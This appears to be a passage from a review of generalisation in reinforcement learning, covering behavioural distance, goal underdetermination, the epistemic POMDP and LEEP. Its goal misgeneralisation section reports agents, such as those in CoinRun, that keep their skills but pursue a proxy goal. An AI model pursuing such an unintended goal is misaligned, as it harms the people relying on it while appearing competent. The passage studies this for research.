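| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
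| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The environment was the same in both tests, so under a definition based on contexts, there was no shift. But the agents had learned different ways to run. Each humanoid agent held its upper body in its own fixed posture, and the states that different agents visited hardly overlapped. An agent that took over from another had to correct the posture without falling. Ant has four legs and rarely falls, which probably explains its low failure rates.

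Algorithms designed to withstand small errors in observation helped only somewhat on Humanoid and Hopper, and on Walker2d they failed about as often as ordinary PPO. A stranger agent's posture is a much larger change than those errors.

Lan and colleagues reduced these failures by modifying SAC so that some training episodes began from states the agent had visited earlier in training, favouring those where its estimated return was now low. On Humanoid, this cut the failure rate on other SAC agents' states from 38.0% to 5.8%, with no loss in ordinary performance and no extra training steps. The method requires a simulator that can return to a saved state, which a real robot cannot do.

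### Behavioural distance

States describe what one agent goes through in one environment. To compare two environments from the agent's side, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define a behavioural distance. They treat an environment as a rule-set, which fixes the available actions, the dynamics, the observations and the feedback. At each step the agent's record z consists of its observation, its action and the feedback it receives. The distance between environments E and E′ is

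d(E, E′) = the largest value, over policies π in Π, of D( P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E), P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E′) )

Here Π is a chosen class of probing policies, H is the number of steps, and D is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The definition does not specify which measure to use, but a common choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between each outcome's probabilities under the two distributions.

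Suppose an agent can press left or right. Pressing left pays 1 with probability 0.9 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second, and otherwise pays nothing. Pressing right has the same effect in both. If a probe always presses left, the one-step distance is

½ × ( |0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3| ) = 0.2

If the only probe always presses right, the distance is 0 and the two environments look identical. With the left-pressing probe, a longer test separates them better: the distance is 0.32 over two steps and about 0.59 over ten.

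This definition avoids some of the problems with measuring distance between contexts. Two simulators with different code are at distance zero if no probe distinguishes them. Researchers must choose the probes and H instead of a scale for friction or gravity. Any finite set of probes can miss a difference, so a measured distance is only a lower bound on the distance for a larger class of probes that includes them.

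If returns over H steps lie between 0 and 1 and the records include the rewards, a probing policy's expected return can differ between the two environments by at most the total variation distance, so a small distance is informative. A large distance is much less informative, because new wallpaper in every room can push it to its maximum of 1 without changing the correct action anywhere. Even at a distance of 0.2, whether the best action changes depends on the rest of the environment. If pressing right is rewarded with probability 0.5 in both environments, left is best in both, but if right is rewarded with probability 0.8 in both, the best action switches from left to right.

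### Adding trajectories, tasks or rule-sets

Zhang and colleagues introduced the distance as part of an argument for training agents on more rule-sets. They complain that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different activities, and separate them by what each one adds to training. Consider an agent that books flights on a website:

| What the developer adds | What stays fixed | Example |
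|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | rule-set and tasks | more recordings of the same bookings |
| Tasks | rule-set | requests with new destinations or budgets |
| Rule-sets | nothing in particular | sites with different controls or different booking steps |

A task consists of a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a test of success. New rule-sets bring new tasks and trajectories, but these can also arise under an existing rule-set.

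Many systems produce more than one of these, so Zhang and colleagues classify each by its main product. A product counts as a new rule-set only if it is an environment that agents can use repeatedly, with changed controls or dynamics. They class InfiniteWeb, which generates websites, as adding tasks. If a system only checks that the buttons and pages needed for particular tasks work, they do not count its output as a new environment.

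The boundary between tasks and rule-sets is less clear in the mathematics. The paper requires that a new task leave the interaction process unchanged, but it allows the feedback to include rewards and the results of success tests. If the goal in a maze moves, the reward arrives at a different time, and a probe that walks to the old goal would detect the difference, so the new task counts as a new environment under behavioural distance. The distinction works best if the feedback includes only what the environment reports regardless of the goal, such as error messages, and the success test is separate.

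The categories also do not depend on reachability. If the layout of a Procgen level is part of its starting state, a new level is a new task under the old rule-set, even though the agent could never have reached it from the training levels.

### What a developer can check before deployment

A developer can run the Amidar tests and the relay tests before deployment. Both require only the trained agent, some other agents or human players, and a simulator that can start from chosen states. An outside evaluator who has the environment but not the training records can therefore run them too, but cannot rule out that the agent visited a supposedly new off-policy state during training.

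Reachability is easy to check in a small grid, where a program can list every state. In a large game, failing to reach a state is only weak evidence that it is unreachable. Sometimes the developer can determine reachability from the rules, for example when no action can change the background colour. The developer can also sort the training material into trajectories, tasks and rule-sets in advance, but cannot tell from this which of them will change once the agent is in use.

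Estimating behavioural distance in advance requires access to both environments. For example, a company can probe a copy of the website where its agent will work, but not the redesigned site that will replace it next year. After the redesign, it can compare records of the agent's interactions with the two sites. But those records come from a single policy trained to book flights, not to expose differences between the sites, so they may miss some.

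Unless the simulator closely reproduces real use, operators also can't know how often an agent will leave familiar states until after they deploy it. The agent's own estimate of its future return might give some warning. In the relay experiment, Lan and colleagues found that SAC agents' estimates on Humanoid averaged 590 in their own states. In other SAC agents' states, their estimates averaged 305 where they went on to succeed and 103 where they failed. On Hopper, the three averages were 363, 355 and 337, too close to be of much use. In Amidar, the DQN consistently overestimated its return in off-policy and unreachable states, so its estimates would have given an operator false confidence just when the agent was about to fail.

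## When training leaves the right behaviour undetermined

Even if a developer could foresee every situation an agent will meet after deployment, the agent might still act wrongly, because its training may be compatible with more than one behaviour in those situations. This can happen in environments small enough to describe in a few sentences. When it does, a better algorithm, more data of the same kind or a faster computer will not help.

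### Two families that agree throughout training

An agent might be trained in a room with a coloured light and two buttons. In each episode, it sees the light, presses one button and receives a reward of 1 or 0. During training the light is always red or green. The left button gives a reward of 1 when the light is red, and the right button does when it is green. After training, the agent enters a room with a blue light.

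Two families of environments fit this description. They share the red and green rooms, but under a blue light the left button pays in family L and the right button pays in family R. Training in L produces the same observations and rewards as training in R, so a learning algorithm must return the same policy in both. (An algorithm that makes random choices returns each possible policy with the same probability in both.) Let p be the probability that the policy presses left under a blue light. Its return in the blue room is p in L and 1 − p in R, so its average over the two families is

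½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

A larger network or a different algorithm can change p but not the average, and more training would only add more red and green rooms.

The agent is less likely to succeed if it has to be right several times. Suppose there are k new colours, and the rewarded button under each colour is independent of the others. There are then 2ᵏ families, one for each way of assigning rewarded buttons to colours, and any set of choices is entirely correct in exactly one of them. Averaged over the families, the agent therefore has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of pressing the correct button under every new colour. With ten new colours, that chance is 1 in 1,024, although the agent still gets half of the colours right on average.

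These results assume that no family is more likely than another. If L has probability q, a policy that always presses left under a blue light earns q on average. But the agent cannot learn q from training, because both families predict the training records equally well, so by Bayes' rule the records leave q unchanged. The value of q has to come from prior knowledge, such as a designer's experience of similar rooms.

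The argument can also fail when the rooms share structure, because an agent can then learn about the new room from the training rooms. Suppose each button has a coloured patch, and pressing the button whose patch matches the light always gives a reward. An agent that considers only rules about matching colours would learn the right rule from the red and green rooms and could apply it in the blue one.

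Feedback during the test helps too. If the agent can press ten times in the blue room and sees its reward each time, it can start with the left button and switch if that gives no reward. On average it loses half a reward on the first press and nothing afterwards, so it averages 0.95 per press. Feedback doesn't help if the first mistake ends the episode, as when an agent steps into lava, and making good choices before any feedback arrives is hard even within the training distribution.

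Kirk and colleagues suspect that something like the No Free Lunch theorem applies to generalisation in reinforcement learning. Wolpert and Macready's theorem states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. By analogy, a method that improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others. Kirk and colleagues do not prove this, but the blue room is a simple case where any change that raises the agent's return in L by 0.1 lowers it in R by 0.1.

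The argument rules out a general guarantee, but agents may still do better than chance in practice, because real environments have a great deal in common and a designer usually knows some of it. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner caution in a footnote to *Proposal*, their 2021 plan for research on scaling, that sufficient generalisation might be unattainable even in simpler environments, depending on the meaning of "out-of-distribution".

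### One policy for every environment

No policy is best in the blue rooms of both L and R. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) argue that a benchmark should avoid this by having at least one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Researchers can take this for granted in image classification, because no picture has both "dog" and "cat" as its correct label, but in reinforcement learning they can easily break the principle by accident.

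Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot in environments with different gravity. The robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. A policy that receives only one observation at a time cannot distinguish low gravity from high, but the best action differs between them. Even the policy with the highest average return will not be optimal in every environment.

The remedy is to give the policy the information it lacks. A researcher can add the value of gravity to the observation, or let the policy use its history, from which it can infer the value. Irpan and Song cite a robot policy with memory whose internal state had come to encode the physical settings. However, a policy that relies on memory must choose its first action before its history shows any effect of gravity.

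The same remedy works for goals. The agent in the blue room needs information about which button gives reward, just as a self-driving car needs its passenger's destination. If every room had an arrow above the rewarded button, "press the button under the arrow" would be optimal in both L and R.

Showing the agent its goal ensures that a suitable policy exists, but training may still produce a different one. In the red and green rooms, an agent could earn every reward by looking at the colour of the light and ignoring the arrow. Irpan and Song similarly note that even when a benchmark satisfies their principle, a policy can be optimal on the training sample but not on the whole distribution.

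### The sign-chain task

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) describes a task in which the choice of training episodes determines whether transfer is possible. The environment is a row of positions with the goal in the middle. At the start of an episode, the agent sees a sign telling it to move left or right. Every later position looks blank until the agent reaches the goal.

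| Starting point | Side of the goal | Sign | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | "right" | short |
| B | right | "left" | short |
| C | left | "right" | long |
| D | right | "left" | long |

Suppose the agent trains from A and B, then starts its test episodes from C and D. It has learned what both signs mean and needs to distinguish only three situations: it has seen the "left" sign, seen the "right" sign, or reached the goal. This grouping is a state abstraction, a function that treats different histories as the same for choosing actions. With it, the policy works at any distance.

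Mustakim and Lehnert compared a policy that used an abstraction with one that looked up its entire history of observations and actions. At longer distances the history-based policy soon did no better than random choice, because training contained no histories of five or ten steps. Training on both signs therefore permits transfer to any distance but does not ensure it. The training episodes would look the same in an environment where each sign reversed its meaning beyond the distances seen in training. The abstraction rules out that possibility in advance, but they supplied the abstraction themselves.

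Suppose the agent trains from A and C instead, and is tested from B and D. It has practised at both distances, but only with the "right" sign. At B it sees the "left" sign for the first time, and nothing in its training favours walking left over walking right. A person would know what the arrow means, but to the agent it is an unfamiliar symbol. The three-part abstraction does not help, because the agent has never learned what to do in one of the three situations.

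Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that even infinite data and computation would only teach an agent to solve its training task. If the test task is too different, as when an agent that has learned long division has to navigate, the performance loss remains whichever algorithm is used. Their bound on test performance includes a term for this loss.

### New reward locations in a small grid

The abstraction in the sign-chain task fits the problem exactly. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) tested how well agents do with more general kinds of built-in knowledge. The environment is a 7×7 grid with walls around the edge, which leaves 25 cells for the agent. A star marks the reward, and an episode ends when the agent reaches it or after 100 moves.

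Charniak trained agents on between 1 and 16 instances of the grid, each with its own starting point and reward location. The 10 test instances had new reward locations, so the agent could not have reached any of the test states during training. Walking straight to the star is optimal in every instance because the star is always visible, so the benchmark satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality.

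The table shows the share of test episodes the agents completed, averaged over 20 repetitions. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. REINFORCE adjusts the action probabilities directly and samples from them. Each column to the right of REINFORCE adds one more change to the agent.

| Training instances | Q-learning | REINFORCE | + agent-centred view | + symmetry | + entropy term |
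|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 18% | 35% | 89% | 94% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 62% | 91% | 96% |
| 4 | 9% | 26% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| 8 | 7% | 24% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 5% | 28% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The results for Q-learning and plain REINFORCE are worse than they look. An agent that moves at random in this grid takes about 56 moves on average to reach the star, so it would complete most episodes within the limit of 100. The agents trained with these two methods had learned behaviour that kept them away from the star.

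Charniak explains that an agent trained with one reward location still heads for that location when the star is elsewhere because its input most resembles training situations in which it stood in the same cell, wherever the star was. Almost all the Q-learning agents' test episodes also ended in a loop, with the agent moving up from one cell and straight back down from the next. Choosing actions with some randomness improved Q-learning greatly, but Charniak set that variant aside because it behaved oddly in other ways. Much of the gap between the two algorithms may therefore come from how they select actions at test time, which also made a large difference in Keshari's Miner results.

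The agent-centred view redraws the grid so that the agent is always in the middle. A wall directly to the agent's left then appears in the same place in the input wherever the agent is, so what it learns beside one stretch of wall applies beside another. With this change alone, completion reached about 90% with four or more training instances, but only 35% with one.

Building in symmetry had the largest effect when there was only one training instance. Charniak made the network treat rotated and mirrored views alike, so that learning to walk right towards a star also teaches the agent to walk up, down or left towards one. This also prevents the old mistake of always heading for one fixed corner. Rotating the whole grid moves the star but leaves the walls looking the same, and a symmetrical policy's moves must rotate with the grid.

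The entropy term encourages the agent to vary its choice among equally good actions, so it visits more states in training. It raised completion slightly but made routes longer. With one training instance, the agents took 3.4 moves more than necessary on average, up from 1.5.

The network had no more information about the new reward locations in the last column than in the first. The columns differ in which policies the network could easily learn, and the changes suited an empty grid. In a platform game, where gravity makes falling easier than climbing, treating up and down alike would hurt performance.

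### Goal misgeneralisation

A gridworld agent that walks to where the reward used to be may be navigating well, but to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more damage than an incompetent one.

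Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In the standard game, the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still skilfully reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

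One of the two families here rewards the agent for getting the coin, and the other rewards it for reaching the end of the level. Every training level is consistent with both rewards, so 100,000 levels are no more help than 200 in determining which one applies.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and doing so in more levels helped further. The researchers also measured how often an agent would run into the coin by accident if it were invisible. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end reached it slightly more often than that, so they were not entirely indifferent to it.

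In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so "go to the end" does not quite describe what the agents had learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, but this test suggests the agent would have gone past that location if the wall had not blocked it.

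The part of the network that predicts the return gave its highest predictions when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, one in the choice of actions and another in the prediction of return.

Saying that an agent has a "goal" requires some test of whether its behaviour is goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how well two explanations fit an agent's path. In the first, the agent pursues some reward, and in the second, it follows a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. The agent counts as misgeneralising if it earns little reward but the first explanation fits better. They checked the definition on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. The probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for paths that led to the old goal and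 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a more general result. Suppose two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every training setting, but in some new setting every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal does very badly by the intended one. If a training process guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in training, it may return an agent that pursues the unintended goal. The result shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training will produce it.

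### Which goal the agent learns

The reward in CoinRun does not determine whether an agent will pursue the coin or run to the right. Langosco and colleagues attribute the outcome to the biases of the network and the training algorithm. They expect an agent to prefer a substitute goal that depends on simpler features than the real one or offers more frequent progress.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes agents trained in mazes with keys and chests, where opening a chest uses up a key and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though they needed only half of them.

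In another maze, the agents were trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This suggests that such agents rely more on colour than on shape.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a much larger study, found that shape tended to guide agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result. The study trained 108 PPO agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained with one object, and the other 96 with two in sequence. Each agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Agents were most strongly drawn to crosses. Both teams used convolutional networks, so the type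 of network alone does not determine whether colour or shape has more influence.

The agents' choices between two rewarding objects were largely predictable, even though training never required them to make such choices. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and used these scores to predict which object of a pair the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Agents that later trained with a second object continued to favour features of the first.

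Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It has 57 fitted parameters, shared across 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. The study covers one algorithm, one type of network and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each training sequence.

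This is compatible with the indistinguishability argument, because the model's predictions rely on prior knowledge about the learner, which comes from observations of other agents that learned in the same way. A developer might be able to use a similar model to predict that an agent will run past the coin, but the agent would not learn from it that the developer wanted the coin.

Inspecting the policy itself can give a similar warning. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent trained in a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and tests with new positions confirmed this. The thesis presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved, which looks more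 like a capability failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition.

### Training on the levels that tell the goals apart

Moving the coin in a few training levels works because those levels reward the two goals differently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls them distinguishing levels and studies how many an agent needs. Suppose they make up a fraction α of the training distribution, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops anywhere within ε of the best possible average return may therefore end with this policy.

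This differs from the case of the blue light. If α is zero, the training records cannot separate the goals, so even perfect optimisation may select the wrong one. If α is small but positive, the right goal fits the records better, and the agent can learn the wrong one only because training is imperfect. More training can then help, and in one of the team's three environments much longer training did help slightly.

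Those environments are mazes modelled on the ones Langosco and colleagues used. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the third has keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents in the corner and chest mazes kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every environment.

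The proposed remedy is to select training levels where the policy has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the policy's return. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. If an adversary keeps selecting high-regret levels, the rare levels with cheese outside the corner appear more and more often, until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

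Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an ideal case. If a policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible under any later distribution over the same set of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, so that a single policy can be optimal in every level, as Irpan and Song's principle requires. If part of the level is hidden, the bound needs a correction.

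In practice, the method depends on how well the adversary can find and recognise useful levels. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner maze when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. The strongest one, which could edit levels and used the best possible return in each, succeeded in all three environments even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But calculating the best possible return requires a program written for the particular maze. When the same method estimated it from the agent's past results instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests.

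When no training levels distinguished the two goals, the adversary had none to select. The editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. A designer therefore has to supply a level generator that can produce levels that distinguish the goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

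## Limits that hold even within the training distribution

An agent can do badly even if its designer has a generator that can produce every relevant kind of level, defines the correct reward in all of them, and tests the agent only on levels from that generator. The agent may have trained on too few levels to know how the rest behave. A policy that works on every level may exist but take too long to find. Or the best action may depend on which level the agent is in, and the agent cannot tell this from its observations in time.

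### The zookeeper and the map

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical robot that feeds otters. It trains in a limited number of zoos and must then find the otters in a new one. It can either peek through the enclosure windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always identifies the right enclosure.

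With enough practice, the robot reads every training map perfectly, so training favours using the map over peeking. A new zoo has a new map, which the robot may misread. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, it finds the otters in 80% of new zoos, when it could have found them in 95% by peeking. More practice in the same zoos cannot reveal the problem, because the map always works better than peeking there. Training in more zoos would help by making the robot better at reading maps in general.

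The map contains all the information the robot needs, so a policy that read every map correctly would be optimal in every zoo. The task therefore satisfies Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality. But the training maps are too few to determine how to read all the others. When the robot faces a new map, it is in the same position as if the otters' location were hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability.

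### The epistemic POMDP

Their formal model, the epistemic POMDP, treats the agent's lack of knowledge as a hidden part of the state. Let D be the evidence from training, meaning the dynamics and rewards of the training contexts. A prior P(M) gives the probability of each possible environment M before training, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior P(M | D). Each M is a complete contextual MDP, so it specifies what happens in every context, including unseen ones. In the zoo example, each M is one way of matching maps to enclosures, and all the candidates that remain after training agree on the training maps.

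An episode of the epistemic POMDP runs as follows:

1. The process draws an environment M from P(M | D), and a starting state from M.
2. The agent observes the state s but not M, so the full state is the pair (M, s).
3. Transitions and rewards follow M, which stays the same until the episode ends.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the true environment comes from the prior and the evidence comes from the true environment, then for every policy π

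return of π in the epistemic POMDP = expected test return of π, given D

A policy that is optimal in the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return of any policy. The equality holds because both sides average the return of π over the same posterior. But the condition on the prior is demanding. If a designer's prior rules out the true environment, the equality fails, and the training data may not correct the mistake, as with the blue light.

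Researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning had long used models similar to the epistemic POMDP to decide how an agent should explore while it learns. Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to an agent that has finished training and gets a single test episode. Others have since applied it to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. In *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), the agent is uncertain about the dynamics in states and actions that the recordings hardly cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) distinguishes the epistemic POMDP from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt to tasks from a known distribution. The tasks in meta-reinforcement learning actually vary, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes that there is one true environment and that the agent is unsure which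 one it is in.

### Guessing the same picture twenty times

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task that is almost ordinary image classification. In each episode, the agent sees one picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of ten kinds of clothing, and guesses its label at each step. A wrong guess earns −1 and a correct guess earns 0. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly or after 20 steps.

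A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures learned to give one fixed label to each picture. Its replay buffer was filled beforehand with every possible guess for every training picture, to rule out poor exploration as an explanation. On a new picture, the agent was either right at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out.

Two variants behaved identically to the original agent on the training pictures but did better on new ones. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess. The other tried labels in order from most to least probable.

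If the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, the cost of each strategy is easy to calculate:

| After a wrong first guess | Average number of wrong guesses per picture |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same label | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Guess at random among all ten labels | about 0.88 |
| Eliminate labels, with the right one always last | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |
| Eliminate labels in a random order | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |

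The penalty for elimination is at most 0.9, because there are only nine wrong labels to try. In ordinary classification, which allows a single guess, the penalty would be 0.1 for all four strategies. An agent that commits to its most probable answer, as a classifier safely can, is penalised repeatedly if that answer is wrong.

A policy whose only input is the picture has no record of the labels it has already tried, so it cannot eliminate them and does best by randomising. Ghosh and colleagues show that, with no limit on the number of guesses, it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's posterior probability. If one label has probability 0.9 and the other nine share the rest equally, the policy should choose the most likely label only half the time.

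The square-root policy makes 2.6 wrong guesses per picture on average, whereas the expected number is infinite if the agent repeats one label for ever. Under the 20-step limit, however, the square-root policy makes about 2.06 wrong guesses, slightly more than repeating one label, so random guessing is a poor substitute for memory in this task.

### Why optimal policies can mislead

Standard training optimises a policy for some single environment consistent with the evidence. Ghosh and colleagues give small examples in which this fails.

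In the first, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or switch to another state. There is a 99% chance that every switch earns 1 and a 1% chance that every switch loses 200. Always switching is the optimal policy with 99% probability, but its average reward is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per step

An agent that chose between the two actions at random would lose half as much. Maximising the chance of having the optimal policy is therefore different from maximising the expected return.

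In the second example, there are two ways of switching and two equally likely environments. One switch earns 1 and the other loses 2, and the environments differ in which switch is which. Staying put is not optimal in either environment, but it is the best policy without memory because each switch loses 0.5 on average. (An agent with memory that could see its rewards would try one switch, then keep using whichever one earned 1.) No method that only combines the optimal policies of the two environments could produce a policy of staying put.

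Adding randomness to every choice does not solve the problem either. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom row of a branching tree, and reaching a wrong leaf sends the agent back to the top. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the top and sticks to it, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. If the tree requires 20 choices and the agent deviates 10% of the time at each of the 19 later ones, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.07. Entropy terms encourage randomness regardless of what the agent is unsure about.

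Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, extend the argument to language models that solve mathematical problems, and ask why such a model should ever backtrack. If the model needed only to reproduce the solutions it found in training, backtracking would waste steps. Backtracking helps if the model is uncertain which approach is right and can learn from its failed attempts.

A policy that adapts after failed attempts at test time can provably have an exponentially higher test return than the best policy that does not. In the example used for the proof, the right answer is equally likely to be at any of the four ends of a small tree. A fixed policy reaches it with probability 1/4, while an adaptive one eliminates wrong answers until it succeeds. The advantage doubles with every extra level of the tree, but so does the number of answers the adaptive policy may have to try.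 The proof also relies on a reward after each attempt. A deployed language model usually gets no such reward and must judge its own progress.

The training method BARL trains a model to switch between candidate solutions when results contradict its predictions. On three small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, it outperformed standard reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks. It needed up to 50% fewer tokens on average than GRPO, a common training algorithm. The models' accuracy did not correlate strongly with how often they reflected, so the gain seems to come from more useful exploration rather than more exploration.

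### LEEP

Calculating the true posterior over video games is impractical. Ghosh and colleagues therefore approximate it with an ensemble, a group of policies that train on different samples of the levels. Their algorithm is called LEEP, for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP, and has four parts:

1. Draw several samples of levels, with replacement, from the training levels. Each sample stands for one environment the agent might be in.
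2. Train one policy on each sample with PPO.
3. Penalise each policy for differing from the combined policy.
4. Form the combined policy by giving each action the highest probability that any member gives it, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose four members of the ensemble reach a junction. Three go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. The highest probability any member gives is 0.9 for both directions, so the combined policy goes each way half the time. Averaging their probabilities would make it go left 70% of the time. If all four went left with probability 0.9, the combined policy would too. It therefore acts more randomly where the members disagree, which is roughly where the training levels leave the best action uncertain.

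Ghosh and colleagues justify the penalty theoretically by proving that the combined policy's return, averaged over the sampled environments, is at least the members' average return minus a term that grows with their disagreement. Four policies that each perform very well may therefore perform poorly when combined if they disagree too much.

The tests of LEEP used four ensemble members and four Procgen games in which earlier studies had found large generalisation gaps. Training used the standard 200 easy levels and five random seeds. LEEP had a clearly higher test return than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish the two were about equal, though LEEP varied less between seeds. LEEP had a smaller generalisation gap than PPO in all four games, and worse training performance does not explain this, because LEEP's training returns were at least as high as PPO's.

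The difference was clearest with only 50 Maze levels. LEEP avoided a decline in test return, but PPO's test return fell as training continued, until the agent did worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from.

Further tests on Maze showed that the penalty and the way of combining policies both contributed to LEEP's result. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the members' probabilities also did worse than LEEP. Distral, a similarly structured algorithm for learning several tasks at once, sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve generalisation.

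LEEP does not solve the epistemic POMDP. The researchers acknowledge that its four samples only crudely represent the agent's uncertainty. The theory behind the algorithm also covers only policies without memory, which cannot use earlier failures to rule out options. Because the games were chosen for their large generalisation gaps, the results provide little evidence about games in which PPO already generalises well.

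In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation of why ensembles help. They train several new networks to imitate a fully trained agent and average the networks' outputs. They prove a bound on test performance for environments related by a symmetry that leaves the best action unchanged. In their example, a robot arm trains with its shoulder at four points around a goal, 90° apart, and is tested at every angle.

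The bound improves as the training positions cover the circle more densely. Its measure of coverage, the largest distance between any rotation and the nearest one in training, is about 0.77 for steps of 90° and 0.39 for steps of 45°. The bound also improves with a larger ensemble and more varied training states. The proof assumes extremely wide networks, but in experiments that did not meet its assumptions, an ensemble trained on varied data still generalised significantly better than the original agent.

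### Similar environments with a hidden common solution

More training levels reduce the agent's uncertainty, but using them can take an impractical amount of computation. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked how similar environments must be for an agent to find a good common policy efficiently. In their setting, the environments come from one distribution and share states and actions. An episode lasts H steps, and its total reward lies between 0 and 1.

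They begin with a standard measure of similarity. Between any two environments, the reward for the same state and action differs by at most ξᵣ, and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most ξₜ in total variation distance. A classical result, the Simulation Lemma, then limits how much the expected return of any policy π can differ:

difference in the return of π ≤ H × (ξᵣ + ξₜ)

Suppose several environments have identical transitions and 100-step episodes, and their rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step. Any policy's return then differs by at most 0.01 between environments, so an agent can train in one and do almost as well in all the others. If rewards differ by up to 0.01 per step, the bound on the difference in return is 1, which is useless because returns never exceed 1.

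Malik and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, in a weaker and a stronger version:

- **Weak Proximity:** the environments are similar in the sense above, and one deterministic policy comes within α of the best possible return in every environment, *from the starting state*.
- **Strong Proximity:** the same, except that the policy comes within α of the best possible return *from every state*.

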